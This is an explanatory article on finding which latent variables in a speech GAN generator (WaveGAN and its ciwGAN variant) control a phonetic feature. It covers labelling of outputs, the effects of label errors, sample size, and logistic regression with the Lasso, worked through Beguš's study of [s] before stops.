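# Finding the latent variables that control an output feature in a GAN generator: regression screening and its limits

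## What a GAN generator is and what the screening looks for

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can produce new images or sounds resembling a set of real examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an output, such as a picture or a second of audio. The other, the discriminator, receives a real or generated example and scores how real it appears.

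Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's weights change so that real and generated examples get more clearly different scores, and the generator's weights change so that its outputs score more like real ones. The generator never receives a real example. All it gets is an indirect signal, passed back through the discriminator, about which changes to its output would raise the score. In the 2014 version both networks work on one quantity:

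V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z the list of random numbers, G(z) the generated output, D the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real, and E an average over many draws. Updates to the discriminator push V up and updates to the generator push it down. Networks trained this way often fail, so Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, used a later variant, in which D returns an open-ended score instead of a probability:

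V(D, G) = E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

A penalty during training keeps the discriminator's score from changing too steeply with the input. Under that limit, the largest gap the discriminator can produce between the two averages measures the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Neither formula contains a term for any particular property of the output, so training does not deliberately tie any one of the random numbers to a particular property. If one of them ends up controlling the hair colour in a portrait or the hiss at the start of a word, that is a by-product of training, and somebody has to find it afterwards.

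The list of random numbers is the latent vector, and each number in it is a latent variable. In the audio networks discussed here, the weights stay fixed after training and only the vector changes between outputs, so the same vector always gives the same sound. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, write that the latent space of GANs (the set of all possible latent vectors) "encodes rich semantic information". That claim is about the space as a whole and leaves open whether any single variable means anything by itself.

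According to *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), diffusion models have overtaken GANs for image generation, but developers now often distil diffusion models into GANs to save computation. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. GANs remain in use because they produce an output in one step and their latent variables allow fine-grained control, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

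### WaveGAN, and two things called "units"

Most of the speech studies use WaveGAN, which Donahue and colleagues built by adapting an image generator to raw sound. Its latent vector holds 100 numbers, each drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. It outputs a waveform of 16,384 samples, which lasts just over a second at 16,000 samples per second.

Between the two, the generator expands the vector in stages. A fully connected layer, in which every input has a weight to every output, turns the 100 numbers into a short grid of values: 16 time steps by 1,024 channels. Five convolutional layers then stretch the time axis by a factor of four each, while the number of channels shrinks. At the size that Donahue and colleagues recommend, the dimensions are these:

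| Stage | Time steps | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 16 | 1,024 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 64 | 512 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 256 | 256 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Convolutional layer 5 (the waveform) | 16,384 | 1 |

WaveGAN's generated speech is rough. Donahue and colleagues trained a WaveGAN on spoken digits and asked paid listeners to identify the results. The listeners' answers matched an automatic classifier's labels 58% of the time, compared with 95% for real recordings. Identifying what a WaveGAN has produced therefore requires some judgement by ear.

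The word "unit" can refer to either a latent variable or an internal channel in such a network. The 100 latent variables are inputs, whose values the experimenter draws or sets by hand. The internal units are the channels in the generator's layers, and the network computes their values from the inputs. The table lists 1,984 of these channels in total, excluding the final waveform. Screening here concerns the latent variables.

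The two meet in the fully connected layer. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, describe what this layer computes as a sum of 100 weight matrices, each scaled by the value of its own latent variable. With a constant term b, that is

h = b + z1·W1 + z2·W2 + … + z100·W100

where every matrix W has the same shape as the grid, 1,024 by 16. Raising z11 from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the contribution of W11 everywhere in the grid at once. This is also the only layer with weights that belong to one latent variable alone, as Šegedin and Beguš point out; from there on all the variables pass through the same filters. So a latent variable that predicts a hiss is no "hiss neuron". It is a dial that shifts up to a thousand channels in fixed proportions, and which of those channels go on to shape the hiss is a separate question with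 its own methods.

The index of a latent variable is also arbitrary. Swapping two latent variables together with their weight matrices leaves the generator's range of sounds exactly the same, as does flipping the sign of a variable and of its matrix. A finding about z11 therefore applies only to the trained network in which it was made. If a second network were trained on the same recordings, the finding would give no reason to look at z11 first.

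### Adding a code: ciwGAN and fiwGAN

Training a generator so that certain inputs must affect its output can avoid some of the searching. *InfoGAN* (2016) splits the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a latent code c. In an ordinary GAN, c might have no effect, because outputs with the same distribution for every value of c can still get past the discriminator. *InfoGAN* therefore adds a term to the objective that rewards mutual information between c and the output. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about c from the output, and is zero if the two are independent. It is hard to compute directly, so another network tries to recover c from the output, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

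In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) applied the idea to WaveGAN. Both of his architectures have a third network, the Q-network, which is built like the discriminator except for its last layer. It receives only generated audio and estimates the code used to generate it. Each round of training consists of five updates to the discriminator, one update to the generator based on the discriminator's score, and one joint update to the generator and the Q-network that reduces the Q-network's error. The joint update changes the generator so that the code can be recovered from its sounds.

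The two architectures differ in the form of the code. In ciwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN), the code is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so five code variables distinguish five classes. In fiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN), each code variable can independently be 0 or 1, so three code variables distinguish eight classes. The remaining inputs are latent variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, with 95 in the five-class network and 97 in the eight-class network.

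Beguš trained the five-class ciwGAN on 3,205 recordings of the words *oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year*, without labels for which word each recording contained. He then generated 100 outputs for each code, with the active code variable set to 2 instead of the 1 used in training. A trained phonetician who did not know the details of the experiment transcribed them. One code produced *rag* in 98 of its 100 outputs, and another produced *suit* in 72. The code he assigned to *oily* produced *water* more often than *oily* at that stage of training. The training objective doesn't require codes to correspond to words. It only requires differences in the sound from which the Q-network can recover the code, and Beguš grants that the generator could in principle have used any acoustic property. Words were presumably the easiest to use because there were five codes and five words.

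A researcher knows in advance that the code variables carry information and only has to find out what it is. The researcher doesn't know which of the other 95 inputs matter, or which of the 100 inputs of a plain WaveGAN do, so screening remains useful for both kinds of network. Chen and Elsner (2023), for instance, in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, trained ciwGANs on English and French to study nasal vowels, which French uses to tell words apart and English has only before nasal consonants. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (2025) reports that moving two latent variables together in Chen and Elsner's networks changes the degree of nasality predictably.

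### The running example: [s] and the puff of air

*Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš 2020) developed the screening procedure using a plain WaveGAN with no code. It examines a regularity that English speakers follow without noticing. The consonants [p], [t] and [k] are stops, which means that the speaker blocks the air completely and then releases it. At the start of a word and before a stressed vowel, the release is followed by a puff of air called aspiration, as in *pit*. After an [s], as in *spit*, the puff disappears.

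Beguš took his training data from TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American English speakers. He used 5,463 sequences, all from the beginnings of words. Of these, 4,930 were a stop followed by a vowel, and 533 (9.8%) were [s] followed by a stop and a vowel. The network received only the audio, with no labels or transcription. He measured aspiration as voice onset time, the interval between the release of the stop and the start of vocal-fold vibration in the vowel. In the training data, voice onset time for [t] averaged 55 milliseconds without a preceding [s] and 26 milliseconds with one. The difference was similar for [p] and [k].

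The training data was restricted to two kinds of sequence because, with whole words from the entire vocabulary, the length of the puff might have depended on many things besides [s]. Beguš did include some unstressed vowels, and before those a stop may have hardly any aspiration even without [s], so a short puff does not reliably indicate an [s]. The dependency also spans a gap in the signal, because the silence of the closed stop separates the [s] from the release it affects.

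The generator learned the pattern, though not perfectly. Beguš inspected 2,000 outputs after 12,255 training steps, the first point at which he judged the sound good enough for reliable acoustic analysis. Of these, 156 had [s] before a stop. Their voice onset time was on average 22.5 milliseconds shorter than in a comparison group without [s], while the difference in the training data was 32.4 milliseconds. In 19 of the 156, voice onset time was longer than in any [s] sequence in the training data. Beguš notes that children learning English make a similar error, at first producing too much aspiration after [s].

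Measurements like these show that the generator's outputs follow the rule most of the time, but they don't show how. Beguš had two reasons for wanting to know which latent variables control [s]. Critics of neural networks in linguistics had argued that nobody can uncover what such networks represent, and he wanted a method that would at least partly answer them. He also proposed treating latent variables as approximations of the units of phonetics and phonology, the sounds and features that linguists use to describe words. That proposal would have little support if all 100 variables contributed equally to [s], but much more if a few of them controlled it. He chose [s] rather than aspiration as the target because the presence or absence of [s] was the most prominent feature of the training data.

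### What the screening looks for

Given a full latent vector, there is nothing random about whether the output contains [s]. Chance enters only when some of the numbers remain unspecified. For latent variable number i, the quantity of interest is the probability of the feature when that variable has the value t and the other 99 vary at random:

p_i(t) = P(the output contains [s] | z_i = t)

If this curve is flat across the training range, the variable has no effect on [s] on average, although it may still matter in combination with others. If the curve rises or falls, the variable is a candidate. Because the experimenter draws every latent variable independently, a real slope cannot come from a hidden third factor that drives both the variable and [s], which is the usual worry with correlations. A slope can still appear by chance in a finite sample, and screening 100 variables gives many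 opportunities for this. Careless labelling can also distort the results.

The researcher draws a few thousand latent vectors, generates a sound from each, and keeps the vectors. Someone then labels every sound for the feature, here whether [s] is present or absent. A regression predicts the labels from all 100 latent variables at once and estimates each variable's effect. The researcher ranks the variables by the size of that effect and picks a cutoff; Beguš kept seven. The researcher then tests the top-ranked variables by intervention, fixing one at a chosen value, leaving the others random, generating new sounds, and counting how many have the feature. Finally, to interpret a variable, the researcher moves it in small steps and measures what else changes in the sound, such as the loudness or pitch of the hiss. Šegedin and Beguš write that earlier work on linguistic data relied on labelling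 and regression, and that the main drawback is the large number of outputs somebody has to label.

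## Generating outputs and labelling the feature

Before fitting the regression, the researcher must decide how long to train the generator, which feature to look for, how many outputs to label, and who or what will label them. Mistakes in these decisions affect the ranking of latent variables, and better statistics can correct only some of them.

### The checkpoint and the feature

A generator's weights change throughout training, so the researcher has to pick one saved version, or checkpoint, and the screening results apply to that version. Beguš chose the checkpoint at 12,255 steps after also inspecting outputs from four earlier ones, the first at 1,474. He stopped early because he wanted to compare the network's mistakes with those of children still learning to speak, though he calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary". Stopping early makes the audio less clear. In 8 of the first 175 outputs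 he annotated, he could not measure the puff of air or could not identify the kind of sequence. A later checkpoint might sound clearer, but its weights would be different, so the labelling would have to start again.

A yes-or-no label also needs rules for doubtful cases. Beguš did not count hissing aspiration between a [t] and a high vowel (such as the vowel of *tea*) as an [s]. He did count an [s] with nothing after it, and an [s] followed by a vowel with no stop between them. Different rules would have changed some of the labels and perhaps the ranking.

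The method's first limit is that it can find latent variables only for features that someone thought to label. A latent variable that lengthens the vowel and leaves [s] alone will appear to have no effect in a regression on [s]. One that controls a property phoneticians have no name for will probably appear to have no effect in any regression. Even a feature that someone has thought of can be far too rare for a regression. Beguš noticed that the generator sometimes left out or added a sound, producing sequences that never occur in the training data, such as two stops in a row, but he found only about two such outputs in 3,000.

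### Labelling by hand or with a detector

Beguš generated 3,800 outputs and inspected each one's spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's energy is spread over frequency and time. He found [s] in 271 of them, or 7.13%, compared with 9.8% in the training data. Even at twenty seconds per output, the inspection would take an expert 21 hours. But an expert can apply the rules case by case and notice when an output fits none of them. Beguš grants that he may have mislabelled some outputs, but he thinks there were too few to influence the results. Only one person labelled the outputs, so agreement between labellers can't be used to check this.

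Chen and Elsner used a sample of almost the same size, 3,840 outputs, but labelled it with a neural network to avoid the work of labelling by hand. Their detector takes a short segment of sound and estimates the probability that its midpoint belongs to a nasal sound. They trained the French detector on recordings labelled for both nasal consonants and nasal vowels. Their English corpus, TIMIT, has no labels for nasal vowels, so they trained one classifier to recognise vowels and another to recognise nasal sounds, using nasal consonants as the examples of nasality. They recorded a nasal vowel when both classifiers were positive.

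A detector like this can label any number of outputs with almost no effort. However, it was trained on real speech and may mislabel generated speech, which human listeners also find much harder to identify. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, warn that classifiers built for one context and applied in another are likely to make systematic errors. Chen and Elsner do not report their detector's accuracy on generated audio, which they could have estimated by hand-labelling a few hundred outputs.

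### What random label errors do

Suppose a latent variable affects whether [s] appears. Of 2,000 outputs in which the variable is positive, 200 contain [s], and of 2,000 in which it is negative, 80 do. The overall rate is 7%, close to Beguš's. The regression works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that [s] is present to the probability that it is absent. The log-odds are 0.98 higher in the positive group. The variable's average values in the two groups are about 0.5 and −0.5, one unit apart, so the regression estimate β is also roughly 0.98.

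Now let the labeller make errors that have nothing to do with the latent variable:

| Labelling | [s] labels, variable positive | [s] labels, variable negative | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 200 | 80 | 0.98 |
| Misses 10% of real [s] | 180 | 72 | 0.97 |
| Reports [s] in 2% of outputs without it | 236 | 118 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds of error | 216 | 110 | 0.73 |

Missing one [s] in ten hardly affects the comparison, because both groups lose the same proportion of positives. False positives distort it much more. A 2% error rate on the many outputs without [s] adds about 74 false positives to the 280 real ones. These are split almost evenly between the two groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

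*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports the same asymmetry in simulations. When diagnosis missed infections equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and never gave a false positive, the median estimated odds ratio was within about 3% of the truth. With false positives in just 1% of uninfected people, it came out 8% to 38% too high, so that the vaccine looked less effective than it was. (The miss rates also varied across those scenarios.)

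For small effects, a short calculation gives the size of the shrinkage. Let p be the true rate of the feature, m the share of real cases that the labeller misses, and f the share of false alarms among the other outputs. The rate of positive labels is then q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p), and

β from the labels ≈ β × (1 − m − f) × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

With m = 0.1, f = 0.02 and p = 0.07, the estimate shrinks to about 76% of its true size. If the feature were present in half of all outputs, the same labeller would shrink the estimate to 89%. The multiplier is the same for every latent variable, so random errors lower all the estimates together and mostly preserve their order, but weak effects become harder to tell from chance. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that random errors can also push estimates away from zero in logistic models or with more than one predictor. This is probably less of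 a concern in screening, because the researcher draws the latent variables independently.

### When the errors follow the latent variables

Purely random labelling errors are an idealisation. A fixed detector always gives the same sound the same label, and the latent vector determines the sound, so it also determines whether the label is wrong. *Benchmark Illusion (2026)*, which examines data labelling by language models, states that unbiased estimates in a linear regression require the errors to average zero at every combination of predictor values. In screening, the errors would have to average zero everywhere in the latent space, which is hard for any labeller to achieve.

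A detector that sometimes mistakes a nasal consonant for a nasal vowel can make a latent variable appear to affect nasal vowels when it doesn't. Suppose nasal vowels occur in 10% of outputs whatever the variable's value, while nasal consonants, independently of the vowels, occur in 20% of outputs when the variable is negative and 50% when it is positive. If the detector wrongly reports a nasal vowel in a fifth of the outputs that have a nasal consonant but no nasal vowel, it will label 13.6% of outputs as having a nasal vowel when the variable is negative and 19% when it is positive, a difference of 0.40 in log-odds. Labelling more outputs with the same detector only makes this false effect look more certain.

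Chen and Elsner's English labels are open to this error because the detector's only examples of nasality were consonants. The two variables that ranked highest for nasal vowels turned out to control mainly nasal consonants. Chen and Elsner conclude that the network represents nasal vowels as accompanying nasal consonants, as they do in English. They may be right, but a detector that confused the two sounds could have produced the same ranking.

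A regression on a classifier's labels can mislead even when the classifier is highly accurate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a classifier that flags toxic online comments, on 448,000 comments that people had also labelled. Its accuracy was 92%, but it wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression on Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared when the human labels were used instead.

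Hand labels can have a milder form of the same problem. When Beguš set z14, one of his seven selected variables, to an extreme value, the noise in the outputs fell between an [s] and [s]-like aspiration and was hard to classify. If z14 has a similar effect within the training range, slightly stricter labelling would have changed the estimate for z14 in particular.

A researcher can correct a detector's labels by also labelling a random subset by hand. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a correction of this kind for text that language models have labelled. Each item gets the value

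g + (S/π)(Y − g)

where g is the machine's label or probability, Y the human label, S is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the chance that the item had of going to a person. Suppose that a person checks a random tenth of 3,840 outputs, so that π = 0.1. If the detector gives one of these a 0.8 probability of a nasal vowel and the person finds none, its value becomes 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. As a label for one sound that is absurd, but averaged over all the ways of drawing the subset, each output's value equals its human label. The regression then has to be an ordinary linear one, since the values are no longer 0 and 1. The chance π may also differ between outputs, so for a rare feature a researcher could send more of the detector's positives to the human labeller.

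Wang and Li found that keeping the machine's probabilities, instead of rounding them to yes or no, reduced the error of the corrected estimates in all nine of their comparisons, by 3% to 21% with the simplest form of the correction. Chen and Elsner's detector already produces probabilities. In *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)*, regressions on uncorrected machine labels found false effects 30% to 38% of the time, compared with a nominal 5%, and one correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones. A researcher who can label a few thousand outputs by hand may therefore gain little from a detector.

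### Rare features and sample size

The two speech studies labelled almost the same number of outputs, but Chen and Elsner's labels probably contained much more information. Nasal consonants occur in 36% of their English training data. If their outputs kept that proportion, about 1,390 would be positive, five times as many as Beguš had. A regression compares outputs that have the feature with outputs that don't, and once the group without it is many times larger, adding to that group helps little. For small effects, the information in n labels is proportional to n × p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of positives. Beguš's 3,800 labels therefore contain about as much information as 1,000 labels split evenly.

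Sample size is usually judged by the number of events per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines this as the size of the smaller outcome group divided by the number of parameters the model estimates. For Beguš's linear model, it is 271/100, or 2.7. An old rule of thumb is to have ten, which would require labelling about 14,000 outputs at his base rate.

The rule of ten events per variable has weak support. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) compared three well-known simulation studies of the rule and found that only one supported the figure of ten. Another found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, where Beguš's sample falls, and the third found problems even above ten. Having too few events tends to push estimates away from zero, whereas random label errors usually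 push them towards it. Having too few events also makes separation more likely, which means that some combination of predictors divides the positives from the negatives perfectly and the ordinary estimates grow without limit. Firth's correction, a small penalty added to the fitting procedure, keeps the estimates finite and removed almost all of the bias in van Smeden and colleagues' simulations.

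Newer guidance starts from how much overfitting the researcher will accept. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, give this estimate of the factor by which a model's coefficients should shrink to fit new data:

S = (Δχ² − k)/Δχ²

where k is the number of parameters apart from the constant, and Δχ² is the improvement in fit over a model that knows only the average rate. The usual target is at least 0.9. Beguš's published fit statistics imply a Δχ² of about 1,119 for his linear model with 100 latent variables, so S = 1,019/1,119 = 0.91. The matching sample-size formula gives about 3,350 outputs for a model of that strength. By this standard 3,800 was enough.

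That assessment is probably too generous. Pavlou and colleagues found that the formula gives too small a sample when a model separates positives from negatives very well. They measure separation with the c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative. At a c-statistic of 0.9, the sample had to be at least twice as large as the formula suggested. Beguš's model fits so closely that its c-statistic is probably higher still, which would put the requirement at 6,700 outputs or more. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the shortfall, though only for models with ten predictors, and recommends starting from the formula and then testing the plan by simulation.

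All of this guidance is for models that have to predict well, whereas a screening only has to rank the right variables highest. Overfitting that scales every estimate equally doesn't change their order. Beguš admits that he had few positives per predictor, but thinks more data probably wouldn't have changed the results much, because his later tests confirmed the variables he had picked. Those tests are good evidence about the strongest variables, but weaker evidence that the sample was large enough to identify the moderate ones.

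A simulation can test how reliably the regression ranks the variables. It is easier to set up here than in medicine, where the distribution of the predictors is often unknown in advance. The researcher labels a few hundred outputs to estimate the base rate, then draws artificial latent vectors from the same uniform distribution as the real ones and assigns effects of a plausible size to a handful of the variables and none to the rest. After adding label errors at a realistic rate and fitting the regression many times, the researcher can count how often the variables with real effects rank highest at 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 outputs. If 4,000 is too few, the researcher can generate as many more as there is time to label.

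## Fitting a logistic regression to the latent variables

Once every output has a label, the researcher can estimate how the feature depends on all 100 latent variables at once. An ordinary linear regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds, which can take any value:

logit P(feature) = α + β1·z1 + β2·z2 + … + β100·z100

Here logit P means ln(P/(1 − P)). The intercept α gives the log-odds of the feature when every latent variable is zero, and each slope β gives the change in log-odds for a one-unit rise in its variable. The software fits the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of α and β that make the observed labels most probable.

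### From a slope to a probability

In one of the linear models that Beguš fitted to his 3,800 labelled outputs, the slope for z11 is −1.36, so lower values of z11 make [s] more likely. Suppose that the other latent variables have values that leave the probability of [s] at 7% when z11 is zero. The odds are then 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, and the log-odds are −2.59. Lowering z11 to −1 adds 1.36 and brings the log-odds to −1.23. Turning this back into a probability gives

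P = 1/(1 + e^1.23) = 0.23

Raising z11 to +1 instead gives log-odds of −3.95, or a probability of 1.9%. The probability of [s] therefore varies between 2% and 23% across the training range of z11.

Each one-unit step multiplies the odds by e^1.36, or 3.9, wherever it starts. This multiplier is the odds ratio. But the change in probability depends on the starting point. The same step raises the probability from 50% to 80%, but from 0.2% to only 0.8%.

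The fitted model has an intercept of −6.14, so it gives a probability of 0.2% when all the latent variables are zero. The overall rate is higher, at 7%, because random latent vectors are rarely close to zero in every variable. The intercept and the overall rate imply that the predicted log-odds vary between outputs with a standard deviation of about 3.8 (calculated for this report, treating the sum of so many small terms as normally distributed). With that spread, about one vector in twenty has a better than even chance of producing [s], and these few vectors raise the average to 7%.

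### Why the inputs suit a regression

The experimenter draws the latent variables independently and from the same interval, so their effects can be separated and their slopes compared directly. A slope of 1.3 for one variable and 0.3 for another indicates that the first has the stronger effect. This is harder in a medical study, where age, weight and blood pressure tend to rise together and are measured in different units.

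The usual measure of overlap between predictors is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors can account for. The factor is 1 if there is no overlap, and it shows how much the overlap multiplies the variance of the slope estimate. The highest value in Beguš's linear models was 1.287, which widens the standard error of that slope by 13%. Analysts often start to worry at 5 or 10.

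Even 1.287 is higher than the value of about 1.03 expected from independent draws with 100 variables and 3,800 outputs. The difference probably comes from how the software calculates the factor for a logistic model. The calculation gives most weight to outputs whose predicted probability is near one half, and there are few of those when the feature is rare.

### Slopes that change when other predictors join the model

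Independent predictors do not remove one peculiarity of logistic regression: adding a predictor can change the odds ratio of another predictor that has nothing to do with it. Suppose that a latent variable A has two settings, and that another, B, divides the outputs into two equal halves:

| | [s] with A low | [s] with A high | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with B high | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
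| Half with B low | 5.9% | 20% | 4.0 |
| All outputs | 27.9% | 50% | 2.6 |

A model with both variables gives A an odds ratio of 4, while a model with A alone gives 2.6. Both are correct, but the first describes what A does when B stays fixed, and the second describes what A does on average while B varies. In a linear regression with independent predictors, the two slopes would agree apart from sampling error.

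The gap is large in the [s] study. With the other variables held fixed, the slope for z11 is −1.36. If they vary at random, the fitted model implies that moving z11 from +1 to −1 raises the rate of [s] from about 3% to about 12%, which corresponds to a slope of about −0.7. This second slope is the relevant one for predicting what happens when an experimenter sets z11 and leaves everything else random. Within a single model, the gap has little effect on the ranking because it shrinks all the slopes by a similar proportion. But slopes from models with different sets of predictors are not directly comparable, since a slope of 1.4 from a model with 100 predictors and a slope of 0.7 from a model with one may describe the same effect.

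### Overfitting and separation

With 100 slopes to estimate, maximum likelihood fits some of the random variation in the sample along with the real effects. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, measured the resulting error in simulations with independent predictors and about as many positive labels as negative ones. With 4,000 observations, the estimated slopes were about 1.5 times too large with 800 predictors and about 1.17 times too large with 400.

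Inflating all the slopes by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but the extra random scatter around them can. In one of the simulations with 800 predictors, the estimates for variables with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, whereas the textbook formula gave 2.66. (These numbers are large because the predictors in that simulation had a very small scale.) For a variable with no effect, the standard test also gave a p-value below 5% in 10.8% of cases, and one below 0.01% about fourteen times as often as it should have.

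The [s] study has 38 outputs per latent variable, compared with five or ten in these simulations, which should make its slopes less inflated and less scattered. But only 7% of its outputs are positive, and its latent variables predict the label more strongly than those in the simulations. Sur and Candès found that stronger prediction increases both the inflation and the scatter. The shrinkage factor of 0.91 calculated earlier for this model implies slopes about 10% too large, and the true figure is probably higher. The software's p-values therefore don't reliably show which of the weaker associations are real.

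In the extreme case, called separation, a weighted sum of the latent variables perfectly divides the outputs with the feature from those without it. Doubling all the weights then always makes the labels more probable under the model, so no finite set of weights fits best.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) works out when this happens with normally distributed predictors. If the labels are evenly split and unrelated to the predictors, separation becomes almost certain in large samples once there are more than 0.5 predictors per observation. For a 90/10 split, the limit falls to 0.255. In their simulations with 4,000 observations, finite estimates always existed below 0.24 and never above 0.28. Putting a 7% rate into their formula gives a limit of about 0.21. A regression on 100 latent variables would then usually have no finite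 estimates with fewer than about 480 outputs, even if none of the variables affected [s]. If some do affect it, more outputs are needed.

In most fields, separation happens by chance in small samples. With a generator, it could happen at any sample size, because the latent vector fully determines the output. If [s] appeared exactly when a weighted sum of the latent variables passed a threshold, a sample of a million outputs would still be separable. The slopes in the [s] study are finite and have standard errors of less than 0.2, so a threshold of this kind can't fully determine whether [s] appears.

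Firth's correction, also called the Jeffreys-prior penalty, is one remedy for separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies this penalty and notes that the adjustment Sur and Candès propose for inflated slopes does not work when the maximum likelihood estimates are not finite.

### The Lasso

The Lasso deals with both overfitting and separation by making large slopes costly. Instead of maximising the likelihood alone, it maximises

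(1/n) × log-likelihood − λ(|β1| + |β2| + … + |β100|)

where n is the number of outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary maximum likelihood. If λ is large enough, every slope is zero and the model predicts the overall rate for every output. As λ falls from there, variables enter the model, usually those with the strongest effects first.

A slope can be exactly zero because the penalty has a sharp corner there. Moving βj slightly away from zero costs λ per unit, however small the move. The gain in log-likelihood per unit is the average, over all outputs, of

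zj × (y − p)

where y is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability that the rest of the model predicts. If the size of this average is below λ, the move costs more than it gains and the slope stays at zero. A penalty on squared slopes has no such corner. It costs almost nothing near zero, so it makes slopes smaller without removing any.

The Lasso can miss a large effect. Suppose λ is 0.02 and a latent variable raises the rate of [s] steadily from 7% at −1 to 19% at +1. The rate rises by 0.06 per unit, and a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of one third, so its covariance with [s] is 0.06/3 = 0.02, exactly at the threshold. The variable would get a slope of zero in about half of all samples, although it nearly triples the rate of [s] across the training range.

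Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, the software divides the labelled outputs at random into ten groups. For each of many values of λ, it fits the model to nine groups and measures how well the model predicts the tenth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Most often, researchers pick the λ with the smallest average prediction error. Some prefer a larger λ whose error is nearly as small, because it leaves fewer variables in the model. The chosen λ also depends slightly on how the outputs were divided.

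Cross-validation chooses λ for predictive accuracy, which does not require identifying the right variables. Including a few irrelevant variables with tiny slopes does little harm to prediction, whereas a λ large enough to exclude them all would also shrink the real effects. A non-zero slope is therefore weak evidence by itself that a variable matters.

A slope of zero doesn't prove that a variable has no effect. The effect may be too weak to detect with the number of labels available. A variable that raises the rate of [s] at both ends of its range also tends to get a slope of zero, because a straight line fitted to a U-shape is flat, though curved models can detect such effects. The same happens when a variable promotes [s] if another variable is positive and suppresses it equally if that other variable is negative. The Lasso may also keep one of two strongly correlated predictors and drop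 the other almost arbitrarily, but independent latent variables largely avoid this problem.

### The linear fits of the [s] study

Beguš fitted a linear logistic model with all 100 latent variables and then a smaller one. To decide which variables to drop, he used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters:

AIC = deviance + 2 × (number of parameters)

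The deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood, so a lower value means a better fit. Dropping a variable improves the AIC if the deviance rises by less than 2. Beguš removed each variable from the full model in turn and found 23 whose removal improved the AIC.

He reports the AIC and the number of parameters, from which the deviances follow by subtraction. A model with only an intercept predicts 271/3,800 for every output, and its deviance is

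−2 × [271 × ln(271/3,800) + 3,529 × ln(3,529/3,800)] ≈ 1,953

| Model | Parameters | AIC | Deviance (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 1 | 1,955 (calculated here) | 1,953 |
| All 100 latent variables | 101 | 1,036.04 | 834 |
| 77 latent variables | 78 | 1,007.06 | 851 |

The 100 latent variables thus reduce the deviance by 57%. This overstates how well the model would fit new outputs, because it is calculated on the same outputs that Beguš used to fit the model. Even 100 variables with no effect would lower the deviance by about 100 on average, and by more when the model overfits. The AIC roughly estimates the deviance on 3,800 new outputs, and by that estimate the reduction is 47%.

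Even at 47%, linear, additive effects account for much of what decides whether [s] appears. A perfect model of the generator would reduce the deviance to zero, so the remaining deviance must come from curved effects, interactions between variables and labelling errors. But the overall fit doesn't show how many variables matter, because two strong ones or eighty weak ones could produce the same deviance.

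The number of variables that Beguš dropped is more informative, and suggests that most of the latent variables have at least a slight influence on [s]. By the standard approximation, a variable with no effect has an 84% chance of failing the AIC test. If 50 of the 100 variables had no effect, about 42 should have failed, but only 23 variables did. The number with no effect is therefore probably no more than about 30, even allowing for the extra scatter that Sur and Candès describe.

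Seven variables nevertheless have the largest slopes in the smaller model:

| Latent variable | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| z5 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| z11 | −1.36 | 0.17 |
| z49 | −1.36 | 0.17 |
| z74 | −1.33 | 0.18 |
| z29 | −1.32 | 0.17 |
| z26 | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| z14 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

The largest and smallest of these slopes differ by less than one standard error, so their order means very little. The same seven latent variables also ranked highest when Beguš fitted a Lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation. This is some evidence that overfitting didn't create the group, although both methods used the same outputs and labels.

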